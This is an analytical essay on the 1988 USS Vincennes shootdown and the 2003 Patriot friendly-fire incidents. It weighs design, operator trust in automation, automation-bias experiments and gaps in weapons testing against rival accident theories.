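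Pew also warned that operators tend "to regard the computer's recommendation as more authoritative than is warranted" (reported in Silver, Daly and Styles, 1988, *COSSA Washington Update*). That describes the false altitude poorly, because the computer had the right figure and the officers believed a colleague. His warning about switching tasks fits better. He said that people who must start a new task before finishing the last one make more mistakes, because the switching "puts heavy demands on memory" (quoted in Squires, 1988, *Peril for Pilots*). Rogers's air-defence officer was in that position, since he also had to report to headquarters by radio.

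At the same hearing, Stephen Zornetzer of the Office of Naval Research replied that every branch of the military understood the importance of human factors, according to Silver and colleagues. When Carlucci released Fogarty's findings in August, he had already said the Navy would modify the Aegis displays that showed critical information about approaching targets, the Los Angeles Times reported.

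According to Dotterway, Fogarty recommended that the large screens in front of the captain, which did not show altitude, be made able to do so. He also wanted the Navy to find out why the internal voice circuit had deteriorated when many people used it.

Fogarty's most telling recommendation concerned the stray military IFF reply. When the identification supervisor selected the Airbus, the symbol on his screen followed the aircraft, but his IFF equipment stayed set to the airport. The design made the supervisor's mistake an easy one. Fogarty recommended making the equipment follow whatever track the operator had selected.

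David Meister, a scientist at the Naval Ocean Systems Center, went further, saying in a remark that Dotterway quoted that human error had probably played a major part, but "on the part of the people who designed the system". Glenn Osga, another scientist at the centre, included cluttered displays and too many alerts in a list of common faults in Navy consoles. His list shows how hard the design errors were to correct, because a climb indicator and a warning about changed track numbers would both have added to the clutter. RCA's managers had made that argument about the indicator. But making the IFF equipment follow the selected track would have given the operator one less thing to do.

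### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot's operators had too few ways to intervene. Hawley wrote that the Army included the automatic mode borrowed from Safeguard because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot was only slightly more automated than its predecessor, Hawk. Automatic mode was a much larger step, and it was mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for places where operators can influence the computer's choices during an engagement.

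This mattered less for Safeguard, because people would have accepted a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. For Patriot, it meant that commanders who wanted a second check after the Tornado shootdown had to improvise one from the launchers' standby setting. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director undid that check without meaning to fire.

The inherited automatic mode explains less about the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and apparently chose to fire. The design decision to use broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles mattered more in that case. The designers made automatic mode available, but the Army later chose to depend on it.

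After the shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory began studying the alertness of Patriot operators, and later widened the project to cover twenty years of the system's development. Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares concluded that the operators' apparent failings stemmed from "decisions made years earlier" (quoted in Ding). They attributed those decisions to concept developers and software engineers, as well as to testers, trainers and unit commanders, so their conclusion covers much more than procurement.

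Hawley blamed procurement for making early mistakes hard to correct. He described an "irreversible waterfall" in which officials set detailed requirements at the start, a contractor builds to them, and most of the serious evaluation comes when the system is nearly finished. By then there is rarely time or money to reconsider the design. He told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

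### Ding's theory and its two rivals

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, turned this complaint into a general theory of military accidents. He argues that waterfall development makes accidents more likely because users give feedback mainly at the end. In his account, designers produce confusing displays and miss hazards that users would have pointed out, and the hazards that late testing reveals are too expensive to fix.

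He begins with an earlier Patriot failure. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Patriot's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran, so the system could no longer track the missile precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it.

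Ding compares his theory with two older ones. One is the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. It covers systems that are both complex, so that their parts can interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly leads to the next with no slack to absorb it. Such systems need central control because they are tightly coupled, but because they are complex they also need people on the spot who can use their own judgement. An organisation cannot fully provide both, so Perrow expected these systems to have accidents sooner or later, even with good operators.

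Researchers on high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. They studied groups that run dangerous and complex equipment with few accidents, such as the crews of nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They credit a culture that defers to expertise and learns from failures, and a structure that can move authority up or down as the situation requires. On their theory, accidents should happen mainly in organisations that lack these qualities.

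| Theory | Whose decisions matter most | When they make them | What sets off the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | The military units that run the system | In the system's design and in later use | An unexpected interaction between parts |
| High-reliability organisations | The military units that run the system | After the system enters service | A mistake that grows because operators fail to contain it |
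| Ding's theory | Contractors and procurement officials | Often a decade or more earlier | A predictable problem that nobody fixed |

Ding argues that both older theories neglect what happens before a weapon enters service. This criticism is fair to high-reliability theory but less fair to normal accident theory, because Perrow traced accidents to the structure of the system, which is a result of design.

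The track-number mix-up fits both theories, which shows how hard they are to distinguish. It required a number from the wrong block, an automatic change, a chance reuse and an operator who typed instead of selecting a symbol, which makes it almost a textbook normal accident. Ding replies that designers should have foreseen the danger of changing numbers without an alert. Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis, told Ding that such risks were well established. But designers could have foreseen the general danger without foreseeing this sequence. Ding's argument would be stronger if somebody had warned about the renumbering before July 1988. Jaffe's dispute with RCA is that kind of evidence about the climb indicator, though it rests only on his memory.

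Ding concedes that the false tracks in the Patriot's F/A-18 case fit normal accidents theory best. He thinks his own theory better explains the IFF failures, which operators and pilots already knew about. His theory does fit the Tornado case. But he treats all three incidents as a single case and says the Patriot system "committed" them, although in the F-16 incident the F-16's pilot fired.

He also doubts that more experienced Patriot crews would have made much difference, since they had so little time. Alpha Battery's decision to hold fire, if Riggs's sources were right, is some evidence against this. Its crew had more time than Echo Battery's but still had to know what to look for.

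Hawley, one of the main sources for the waterfall explanation, thought the theories were compatible. He called the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense and wrote that Patriot units did not qualify as high-reliability organisations. He listed three conditions for using automation safely: users who accept that the system can be wrong, expert crews, and a better way of developing weapons. Ding partly agrees. He argues that poor development can produce the complexity Perrow described and can leave even good crews unable to compensate. On that reading, his theory supplements the other two by adding an earlier cause.

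Ding's cases can show how waterfall development contributed to an accident, but not how much it raises the risk of one. He chose the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors, because other researchers had used them to illustrate the older theories. This is a reasonable way to check whether those researchers had missed something. But all three are accidents with systems from waterfall development, which Ding calls the usual method for military software. They leave out the many years in which Aegis and Patriot, developed the same way, shot down no friendly or civil aircraft.

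Ding's only contrasting case is software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. A unit called Kessel Run had developed it in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team repaired it within 12 hours. This is good evidence that the method allows quick repairs, but the software did not have to identify aircraft or decide whether to fire at them. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that the consequences of a failure would have been different. A better test would compare similar weapons developed in different ways.

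### How much of this the 1980s critics had already argued

The design explanation overlaps with the testing warning, since Smith and Borning had argued that nobody can specify in advance every situation a system will face. Ding cites Borning's 1987 paper when he admits that even users who are fully involved in development may not foresee every situation. Parnas had also written that military software becomes reliable through changes made in the field. Short development cycles are intended to allow some of those changes before anybody depends on the software in battle.

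Patriot's control logic, inherited from Safeguard, assumed different conditions in the sky from those Patriot worked in, which resembles Smith's example of the moon at Thule. The climb indicator fits his argument much less well. On Jaffe's account, an engineer knew what operators would need and asked for it more than ten years before the accident, but his managers turned him down. Better consultation might have corrected that, whereas Smith was describing things that nobody involved had thought of.

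The two arguments also lead to different advice. Ding thinks the Pentagon can make weapons safer by changing how it buys software. Hawley gives a practical reason to agree. Specialists often cannot tell whether people and automation will work well together until they can try a prototype. Parnas and Smith thought some faults would remain until a weapon was used in real conditions, however its makers developed it. These views are compatible for Aegis and Patriot, since the makers can correct faults between engagements. Nuclear systems are a harder case, and Ding himself suggests that continuous development without a full specification may not suit nuclear command and control.

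## Did operators trust the machine too much?

However well engineers design a weapon, its operators must decide how far to trust their screens. Aboard the Vincennes, the recorded data were right, but the crew reported something else. In the Patriot shootdowns, the screens showed a missile that did not exist, and the crews accepted it. At first sight, the Patriot cases support the warning that operators would trust computers too much, while the Vincennes counts against it.

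"Trusting the computer" can mean several things. An operator can believe a measurement, such as an altitude, or a label, such as "F-14" or "anti-radiation missile", which a person or program has inferred from measurements. An operator can also think the system is so good in general that its output hardly needs checking. A sailor who ignores the altitude because he is sure of the label trusts the label too much and the altitude too little.

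### Whether the Vincennes crew believed the computer

In Brookings' *In the Loop*, P. W. Singer, who writes about robots and war, gave a popular version of the argument that the crew trusted the computer too much. He wrote that Aegis marked the airliner with an icon that made it look like an F-14, and therefore an "Assumed Enemy". The hard data contradicted the icon, he wrote, but the crew "trusted what the computer was telling them more". Aegis was in semi-automatic mode, so it needed the crew's approval to fire, and Singer wrote that none of the 18 people in the command crew challenged it.

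Fogarty's investigation does not support Singer's account. The hard data on altitude, speed and civil IFF code were also computer output, displayed on Aegis screens. Singer also reverses the order of the labels, since an operator had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" when it left the Iranian coast, before it was labelled an F-14. According to Philipson, at least one officer questioned the label and kept calling out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner.

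Utne Reader's *How Missed Details Led to the USS Vincennes Incident* gives nearly the opposite picture, in which Captain Rogers relied on his own judgement and tried to imagine what the pilot was thinking. The article is second-hand and omits how much of Rogers's information came from one mistaken colleague, but it is closer to the investigation's findings than Singer's account is.

Some recent writers have gone too far the other way. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) wrote that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) wrote that the crew rejected the correct identification, and used the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a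 machine's advice and rely on one's own judgement. The opposite is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Aegis had displayed a civil IFF code, but military aircraft can also send one. The code therefore did not identify the plane as an airliner, and the crew neither followed nor overruled an identification by the computer. The 2024 paper's source for the claim is a 2018 magazine article, not the investigation. Nothing in Fogarty's published findings suggests that anyone saw the correct altitude and decided Aegis was wrong.

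A few details fit the warning that operators would trust computers too much. The tactical information coordinator became certain that the aircraft was an F-14 after one stray, misleading military reply on the IFF equipment. But later civil replies on the same equipment did not change his mind, which looks more like holding on to a first impression than deferring to a machine. If Dotterway's account of the track numbers is right, somebody also believed an altitude that belonged to another aircraft, though this was a reasonable mistake because they had no warning that the track number had changed.

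Carlson's self-doubt aboard the Sides is the clearest sign of trust in Aegis as a whole, though he was deferring to the Vincennes crew as well as their equipment.

An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times of 18 July 1988, printed before the findings came out, argued that a person supervising a strategic defence would be "captive to the computer" because he would have no independent information. This would be true however sceptical he was. The argument describes the Vincennes poorly, because the ship's screens showed the true altitude, but it comes much closer to describing the isolated Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado.

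### What the Patriot crews had reason to doubt

The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the system's software. Whether they trusted it too much depends partly on how likely the system was to be wrong when it labeled something a missile, which depends on what was in the sky as well as on the software. In the first 30 days of the war, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board rounded the ratio to 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile.

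With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate computer will produce a worrying share of false alarms. If it correctly labelled all nine real missiles and mislabelled only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false missiles, and nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. At one flight in 1,000, there would be 41 false missiles, and more than four-fifths of the labels would be wrong. These error rates are illustrative, but Hawley counted two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements, or about 18 percent. In a heavy missile attack, the same software's missile labels would have been correct far more often, because most of the tracks would have been missiles.

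A crew that knew all this could still reasonably fire. If there is a four-in-five chance that an anti-radiation missile is a minute away from your radar, waiting is dangerous. The decision to fire is therefore weak evidence that the crew trusted the machine too much. Failing to check the label is stronger evidence, if the crew had the time and information to check it.

By this standard the Tornado case is ambiguous. The Patriot crew had about a minute but no picture of the wider airspace, and Atherton, writing for Brookings, concluded that Patriot's soldiers were not in a position to question its sensors. CSET's paper says that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a shot at a misidentified track. That would fit the Tornado case, but the paper does not specify the incidents.

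The Center for Naval Analyses' account of the F/A-18 case makes the operators look worse than Hawley's does. The Center says one of them approved the shot without checking, while Hawley says the tactical director never meant to fire. Both say that people believed a false track, but they disagree on whether that belief was enough to cause the launch.

Hawley thinks the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Kahn and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that if standing procedures require people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior commanders rather than an operator's automation bias. An obedient crew and a biased crew would behave the same way, so the shootdowns cannot show that people naturally defer to computers, though they do show that an army can train people to do so.

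### Vigilance and supervisory control

Hawley's explanation is broader than trust. In what he calls in-the-loop control, a person makes all or most of the decisions and the machine helps. Under supervisory control, the machine runs the task while the person sets goals, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Automatic mode moved Patriot's crews from in-the-loop control towards supervisory control, which Hawley thinks people are very bad at.

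Hawley gives the same reasons as Bainbridge. People cannot stay vigilant for long over a quiet screen, and an operator who has only been watching understands the situation poorly when an alarm comes. Hawley took General Vane's "one minute of panic" to mean the crew's scramble to work out what was happening.

Both problems can occur even when operators don't trust the machine. A disoriented operator could deeply distrust Patriot and still fail to find a reason to overrule it in time. That failure belongs under the automation warning. A lack of vigilance also explains little about the Tornado shootdown, because the crew were watching for missiles and reacted quickly when they thought they saw one.

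Hawley connects the two ideas through complacency, the habit of skipping checks on a system that has long worked well. After 1991 the Army also reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews, and its own board of inquiry later criticised the training for favouring "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever mode it is in.

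The Army's response after 2003 provides a rough test of how much trust mattered. It accepted that Patriot could be wrong and began teaching trainees to query the system about its classifications. According to Hawley, similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Telling crews to trust the machine less was evidently not enough to prevent them. But training had not become much longer, so the tests do not show how sceptical crews would perform if they were well trained.

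Trusting the machine too little can also cause failures. Hawley wrote that in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, operators who intervened too often could be overwhelmed and prevent the system from doing its job.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

In a 2024 CSET paper comparing the two services, Kahn and colleagues found that Aegis and Patriot offer nearly the same choices, from identifying tracks by hand to letting the computer fire unless somebody stops it. If so, differences in how crews use the systems should come from the organisations.

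Kahn and colleagues write that the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on people. A 2002 Army manual made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even in an automatic mode. Both services still had disasters, which Kahn and colleagues take as proof that neither approach removes the risk.

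That modest conclusion is sound, but the comparison is weaker as an explanation of the Vincennes shootdown. The paper's main evidence for the Navy's scepticism is a training manual from 1991, which was three years after the shootdown and may reflect lessons from it. The manual warns that IFF equipment can malfunction, but it also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors who followed that advice would distrust the equipment and still treat an unidentified airliner as hostile.

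The comparison also cannot show which approach is safer. It covers one naval accident and two Army ones, fifteen years apart and in very different airspace, and omits the number of tracks each service's crews judged correctly. A footnote in the paper cites another explanation for the Vincennes shootdown. In studies from the Navy's research programme on decisions under stress, researchers blamed the display and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes.

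### Experiments on automation bias

Laboratory experiments can separate causes that occur together in accidents. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an early experiment in which people did a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. People with the computer missed events that it had not flagged (errors of omission). They also followed wrong recommendations although reliable instruments contradicted them. These errors of commission are the kind that the trust warning predicts.

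A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite in the 2026 paper, found that people made more such errors with consistently very accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This fits Hawley's point about complacency, since Patriot's successes may have made its rare mistakes harder to catch.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defence. Respondents learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They then identified ten partly obscured aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether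 the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to overconfidence in it, more so than those who knew least, and those with more experience judged it better.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

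| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which they switched to wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds in which they did not switch after correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 percent figures cover the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the answer themselves. They appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, which would explain why they are only about half the estimates below them.

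Kahn and colleagues read the last row as algorithm aversion and concluded that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Their rate of rejected good advice is probably too high, because the number of rounds analysed is almost exactly what one would expect if every easier round with AI advice counted. In that case, someone whose first answer was right, and who kept it after receiving correct advice, would count as having rejected the advice.

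The difference between the groups in following bad advice is more convincing, and it remained after adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds. Military training may not have caused it. The public took the survey three years before the cadets did, and West Point students differ from other students in more ways than the survey measured.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was said to have been extensively tested, so what an organisation tells people about a system affects how far they rely on it. They responded almost equally to human and AI advisers. If that holds in combat, the officer on the Vincennes who believed his colleague and the Patriot crews who believed their screens may have shown much the same weakness, one that is not peculiar to computers.

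The experiment found low rates of automation bias among cadets, which is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about combat crews. It does not show that Patriot crews in 2003 were free of the bias. The respondents formed their own opinion before they saw any advice, so the experiment measured how easily a machine could change their minds. A Patriot crew had no earlier opinion, because the track came with a label. The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, whereas Patriot's operators were used to a system that usually seemed right. Respondents worked alone, and a wrong answer could not kill anyone. The Los Angeles Times reported that even the Vincennes crew's simulated combat had lacked the pressure of battle.

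### Evidence that would settle the point

Better records might have shown whether operators trusted the machine too much in the accidents themselves. For Patriot, investigators would need to know which data each operator called up before the launch and how crews had handled every other false missile track of the war. If crews had usually checked such tracks and held their fire, the shootdowns were isolated lapses. But according to Riggs, the battalion's recorders were not working. Echo Battery's decision to hold its fire the day after White's death suggests that a crew's trust can collapse quickly.

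The Vincennes recorded its Aegis radar data and radio circuits, but Roberts notes that nobody recorded the internal voice communications. So investigators could compare the sailors' memories with the recorded altitudes but could not establish who had called out which figure, or when.

An experiment with qualified Patriot or Aegis crews could still test the general claim. Researchers would show crews a false threat in a simulator, with contrary evidence one or two steps away, and record whether anyone looked for it. They would randomly vary whether the false label came from the computer or a colleague, and how long the crew had to decide. If crews with plenty of time still fired without checking, and did so more often when the label came from the computer, that would strongly support the trust warning. If extra time removed most of the errors, the automation warning would explain them better.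 If a colleague's mistake misled crews just as often, the problem would be misplaced trust in general, and replacing the computer with a person would not fix it.

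## Were the conditions untested, or the faults known and left?

An accident supports the warning about testing only if no test could have exposed the fault behind it. The public record on Aegis points mostly to tests that were never run, while the record on Patriot points mostly to known faults.

### What the Navy tested Aegis against

On 26 July 1988, three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the Airbus, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Weapons Testing*, a report on how the Pentagon tested weapons. It covered six weapons, including Aegis. The auditors did their fieldwork between September 1987 and March 1988, so, as Ding points out in *Machine Failing*, hindsight is unlikely to have shaped what they found. But critics helped start the audit. Denny Smith, the congressman who attacked long-range weapons in the press that July, was one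 of the four members who had requested it.

The auditors were formally examining the Aegis system for a new destroyer, the DDG-51, which had not yet gone to sea. The Pentagon had judged that system largely on trials of Aegis cruisers in 1983, 1984 and 1986, so the auditors studied those trials too. The Vincennes was in the same class as those cruisers.

In the cruiser trials, crews defending their ship against drones could work out much about the attacks beforehand. Safety rules and the shape of the test range meant the drones could come only from a predictable direction, and Navy testers conceded that it took no "mental magician" to know where that was. Notices gave the time of a test to within six to eight hours and named the type of aircraft that would launch the drones, from which the crew could infer the type of drone. Before each test with radar jamming, aircraft dropped chaff, which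 confuses radar, and then left the area.

The testers also argued that these clues were irrelevant because Aegis could run without human intervention. That argument looks weak after the Vincennes, where the computer had the right altitude but people passed on the wrong one. Trials can't reveal how a crew will make such errors if they treat the crew as optional.

The published audit does not mention civil air traffic in any Aegis trial. One of the many classified passages that censors deleted might describe a trial with such traffic, but the auditors' questions make this unlikely. They asked whether the targets and threats resembled real ones, but did not ask about aircraft that the crew should leave alone, and they found no significant problem with the physical environment of the Aegis trials. An earlier GAO report had named Aegis and Patriot among weapons that the services would deploy without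 fully demonstrating them in representative combat conditions. That report was also about enemies, since it complained of a shortage of simulated jammers and target drones.

If every drone was a target, crews in these trials hardly had to ask whether a contact was hostile. They also had little reason to doubt the intelligence they received beforehand, because the auditors found no trial in which it was missing or wrong. A crew trained this way would learn to expect an attack after a warning. In July 1988 the Vincennes had received a warning of an attack over the holiday weekend, and no air attack came. The audit does not indicate whether the ship's crew had taken part in the trials.

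Some of these limits were unavoidable, since nobody can safely fire live missiles near an airliner. GAO accepted that time, money and safety restrict every trial, but judged that many problems across the six weapons were avoidable. When the Navy's testers said they could not measure results properly in the open sea, the auditors replied that a system for controlling drones far from shore already existed. In 1983 the Pentagon's chief tester, an admiral, had rejected a draft plan for the DDG-51 because the land site at Moorestown, New Jersey, was not realistic enough. He wanted live missile firings against realistic targets before a major production decision, but the auditors found no such firings in any plan.

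Including airliners in a trial would have been easier than that, because the crew would only have had to identify them and simulate the shots. Civil traffic was not hard to find either. According to Lockheed Martin, crews at the Moorestown site can test the system by tracking commercial flights around New York City. It is unclear whether they did so in the 1980s. Tracking an airliner is also much easier than deciding during a gunfight whether an aircraft is an airliner.

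An unannounced trial with a busy crew and an airport shared by fighters and airliners could well have revealed that the IFF equipment stayed set to the airport after the operator selected an aircraft. It might also have revealed how one insistent crew member could mislead the captain. No trial could have made the crew believe they were about to die, so Borning's point that nobody can rehearse a real crisis still applies to part of what happened. The rest of the Vincennes case supports the advice to test under real conditions, but not the claim that such testing is impossible.

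Smith told the Los Angeles Times in August 1988 that crews had "never been stressed realistically" in operational tests. That went a little further than the auditors, who wrote that most trials of the six weapons had stressed people and equipment to at least some degree. Eleanor Chelimsky, who directed the GAO division responsible, was more careful when she testified to Congress that September. She said that because of shortcomings in the tests, estimates of performance tended "to be biased upward", and that performance under more realistic stress remained unknown (Chelimsky 1988, *Weapons Testing*).

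Congress had created an independent Pentagon test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 to prevent this. The office told Congress that the Aegis trials had been adequate. The auditors concluded that the evidence did not support that claim and that the office had left out known limitations. They found no sign that the office had affected the production decision except by supporting it.

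Four days after the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times reported that Pentagon experts had known for years that weapons like Aegis had no sure way to identify an aircraft beyond sight. But this was a limit of the technology as a whole, and no one had a fix that the Navy could have bought.

### What people knew about Patriot before 2003

The Army had more specific warnings, including Mode IV's poor record in exercises. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Philip Coyle, the former head of DOT&E, offered an explanation in a comment quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. He said IFF had "not been seen as an important defense acquisition program" in the way that expensive, highly visible programmes were. The radios that identify friendly forces are spread across thousands of aircraft, ships and batteries, and no one service gets much credit for improving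 them.

The other warning is closer to the Tornado shootdown. *Machine Failing* quotes Scharre as writing that operational testing had identified the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army had neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. This is the most damaging claim about Patriot's testing, though the test report itself would be stronger evidence for it.

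Someone could know about these faults without knowing that a Tornado would be lost. The RAF board thought a power supply had probably failed in that aircraft, and this may have been unrelated to the failures in exercises. But Patriot's rules counted a missing reply as a sign of a missile. Anyone who knew that replies often failed and that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft as missiles had enough information to see the danger.

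The false ballistic missile tracks are better evidence for the warning about testing, because crews encountered them only after deploying. If Postol's guess about neighbouring radars is right, a trial would have needed several batteries transmitting at the same time, which was possible but expensive. The fault appeared in real use, as Parnas would have expected, but early enough for the Army to have warned other crews before anyone died.

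| Fault | When people first noticed it | Could a trial have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mode IV replies fail | In exercises before 2003 | Yes, exercises did |
| Patriot takes aircraft for anti-radiation missiles | In operational tests before 2003, according to Scharre | Yes, tests did |
| False ballistic missile tracks | During deployment, shortly before the invasion | Perhaps, with many radars operating together |
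| IFF on the Vincennes stays set to the airport | After the shootdown, as far as is known | Probably, with civil traffic and a busy crew |
| Crew misreports a correct altitude in its first battle | After the shootdown | Only in part |

By the standard set at the outset, the two faults at the top of the table count against the testing warning, because testing found them. The Army went to war without fixing them, which supports a different warning, that institutions can learn of a danger and fail to fix it because nobody with the money or authority treats it as urgent. Parnas would not have been surprised that fielded weapons had faults, but his case against SDI depended on errors that nobody could find in time.

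The two warnings call for different remedies. If trials cannot expose the important faults, a government should avoid depending on the weapon, or at least expect it to fail in its first real battle. If trials do expose them, testers need the power to delay production or insist on repairs. GAO thought the existing law and directives were adequate and that Pentagon managers only needed to follow them better.

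The Pentagon's response to the 2003 shootdowns favours the institutional explanation, because its test office requested tests under the conditions in which Patriot had failed. In a 2005 *Annual Report* entry, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, the office asked the Army to test Patriot during exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. It also asked for more simulators that could present a battalion with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, partly to reduce the chance of undiscovered problems.

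Eight years later the request for such exercises was still open. DOT&E's *Patriot*, its report for the 2013 fiscal year, says the Army had satisfactorily addressed 14 of 21 earlier recommendations, but the exercises were among the remaining seven. Those seven also included a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, the type of missile Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for. The office wanted that test to check the Army's models and simulations. It also judged that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements" and asked for unannounced target launches in testing. GAO had criticised the Aegis trials for a similar lack of surprise 25 years before.

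### One loss in 20,500 flights, or two firings in eleven

In the first 30 days of the war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's defenders and critics can both find support in these figures.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one per 20,500 sorties (about 0.005 percent). But it fired on eleven occasions, nine times at missiles and twice at friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of its engagements were mistakes. A pilot would care more about the first figure, and an officer deciding whether to believe Patriot's next missile warning would care more about the second.

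The second figure, 18 percent, also depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 instead of nine and Patriot had engaged them all, two mistakes would have been about 2 percent of Patriot's engagements, although the danger to each friendly flight would have been the same. The 18 percent therefore fairly describes how the computer performed in that war, but it is a poor measure of how good the computer was.

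Some accounts count twelve Patriot engagements in the conflict. *Machine Failing*, for example, says the three friendly-fire incidents made up 25 percent of that total. The twelve include the incident in which an F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, and there is no evidence that the battery fired back. Twelve may be a reasonable count of events involving Patriot, but Patriot fired in only eleven of them.

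The flight figure makes Patriot look safer than it was for the aircraft most at risk, because many flights never came near a battery. If only one in ten passed within range, the rate for those flights would be one loss per 2,050. After the F/A-18 shootdown, about halfway through the 30 days, crews also needed specific approval to fire. If the flights were spread evenly, only about 19,000 took place before that change, or roughly one loss per 10,000.

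The losses look much rarer when counted per encounter between an aircraft and a Patriot unit. The Defense Science Board noted about 60 Patriot fire units in the region, 22 of them from other countries. If every flight had met every unit once, there would have been 2.46 million encounters, with fewer than one loss per million. The board asked for protected return routes for aircraft as well as better IFF, since routes that avoid the batteries reduce the number of encounters.

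These rates exclude times when a crew saw a false missile and held its fire, or when a pilot escaped a radar lock. The rates are also very uncertain because they are based on only two losses. If the losses had been independent chance events, a standard 95 percent interval would run from about one loss per 5,700 sorties to one per 170,000.

The warning about testing still holds in part, because the losses were rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,500 sorties, the Army would need about 61,000 test flights without a mistake, about 50 percent more than the coalition flew in that month of war. Testers can find kinds of fault in trials, especially if they create difficult encounters, but they cannot easily measure how often a rare fault will kill someone.

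### How sure a captain should be

In the 8 July 1988 issue of RISKS Digest, Clifford Johnson asked at what odds, such as 50-50, 60-40 or 90-10, a commander may declare a radar contact hostile when it could be an airliner. He inferred from Admiral Crowe's quick support for Captain Rogers that Crowe thought almost any possibility of an attack was enough. Johnson thought the odds would have to be well above even, because the military should value civilian lives above its own.

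Johnson gave no formula, but a simple one lies behind his question. Let *p* be the chance that the contact is hostile, *A* the number of people who will die if it is an airliner and the captain fires, and *D* the number of people on the ship who will die, on average, if it is hostile and he waits. Firing saves lives on average only if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, which means *p* > *A* / (*A* + *D*).

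If an attack would kill 290 sailors on average, as many people as were on the airliner, the captain should be more than 50 percent sure the aircraft is hostile before firing. If it would kill only 32, perhaps because it would probably fail, he should be 90 percent sure. Counting each civilian death twice, in the spirit of Johnson's view, would raise the 50 percent threshold to 67 percent. Johnson had seen reports that an F-14 was no real threat to such a ship, and if they were right, the threshold was high.

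Other contributors to the same issue set it much lower. Henry Spencer, of the University of Toronto, wrote that anyone who wants to survive in a war zone will tend to shoot first, and that waiting to see is very hazardous. Philipson recalled a Second World War pilot who kept well away from Allied ships because their policy was that it was better to lose a friendly aircraft than a ship. Both were in effect arguing that *D* is large. The formula cannot determine whether it is, but it separates disagreement about the danger from disagreement about whose lives count for more.

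The captain also has to know *p*, and a reply in August explained how easily he could get it wrong. C. Feehrer, writing in RISKS Digest (1988), pointed out that a commander usually has only a report of the evidence. Suppose a radar picture is nine times as likely during an attack as at other times. If the report of that picture is only 90 percent reliable, Feehrer calculated, the ratio falls from 9 to about 4.3. The post does not include the working, but a simple calculation gives a similar ratio. If the picture appears in 90 percent of attacks and 10 percent of other cases, and one report in ten is the reverse of the truth, the picture will be reported in 82 percent of attacks and 18 percent of other cases, a ratio of about 4.6.

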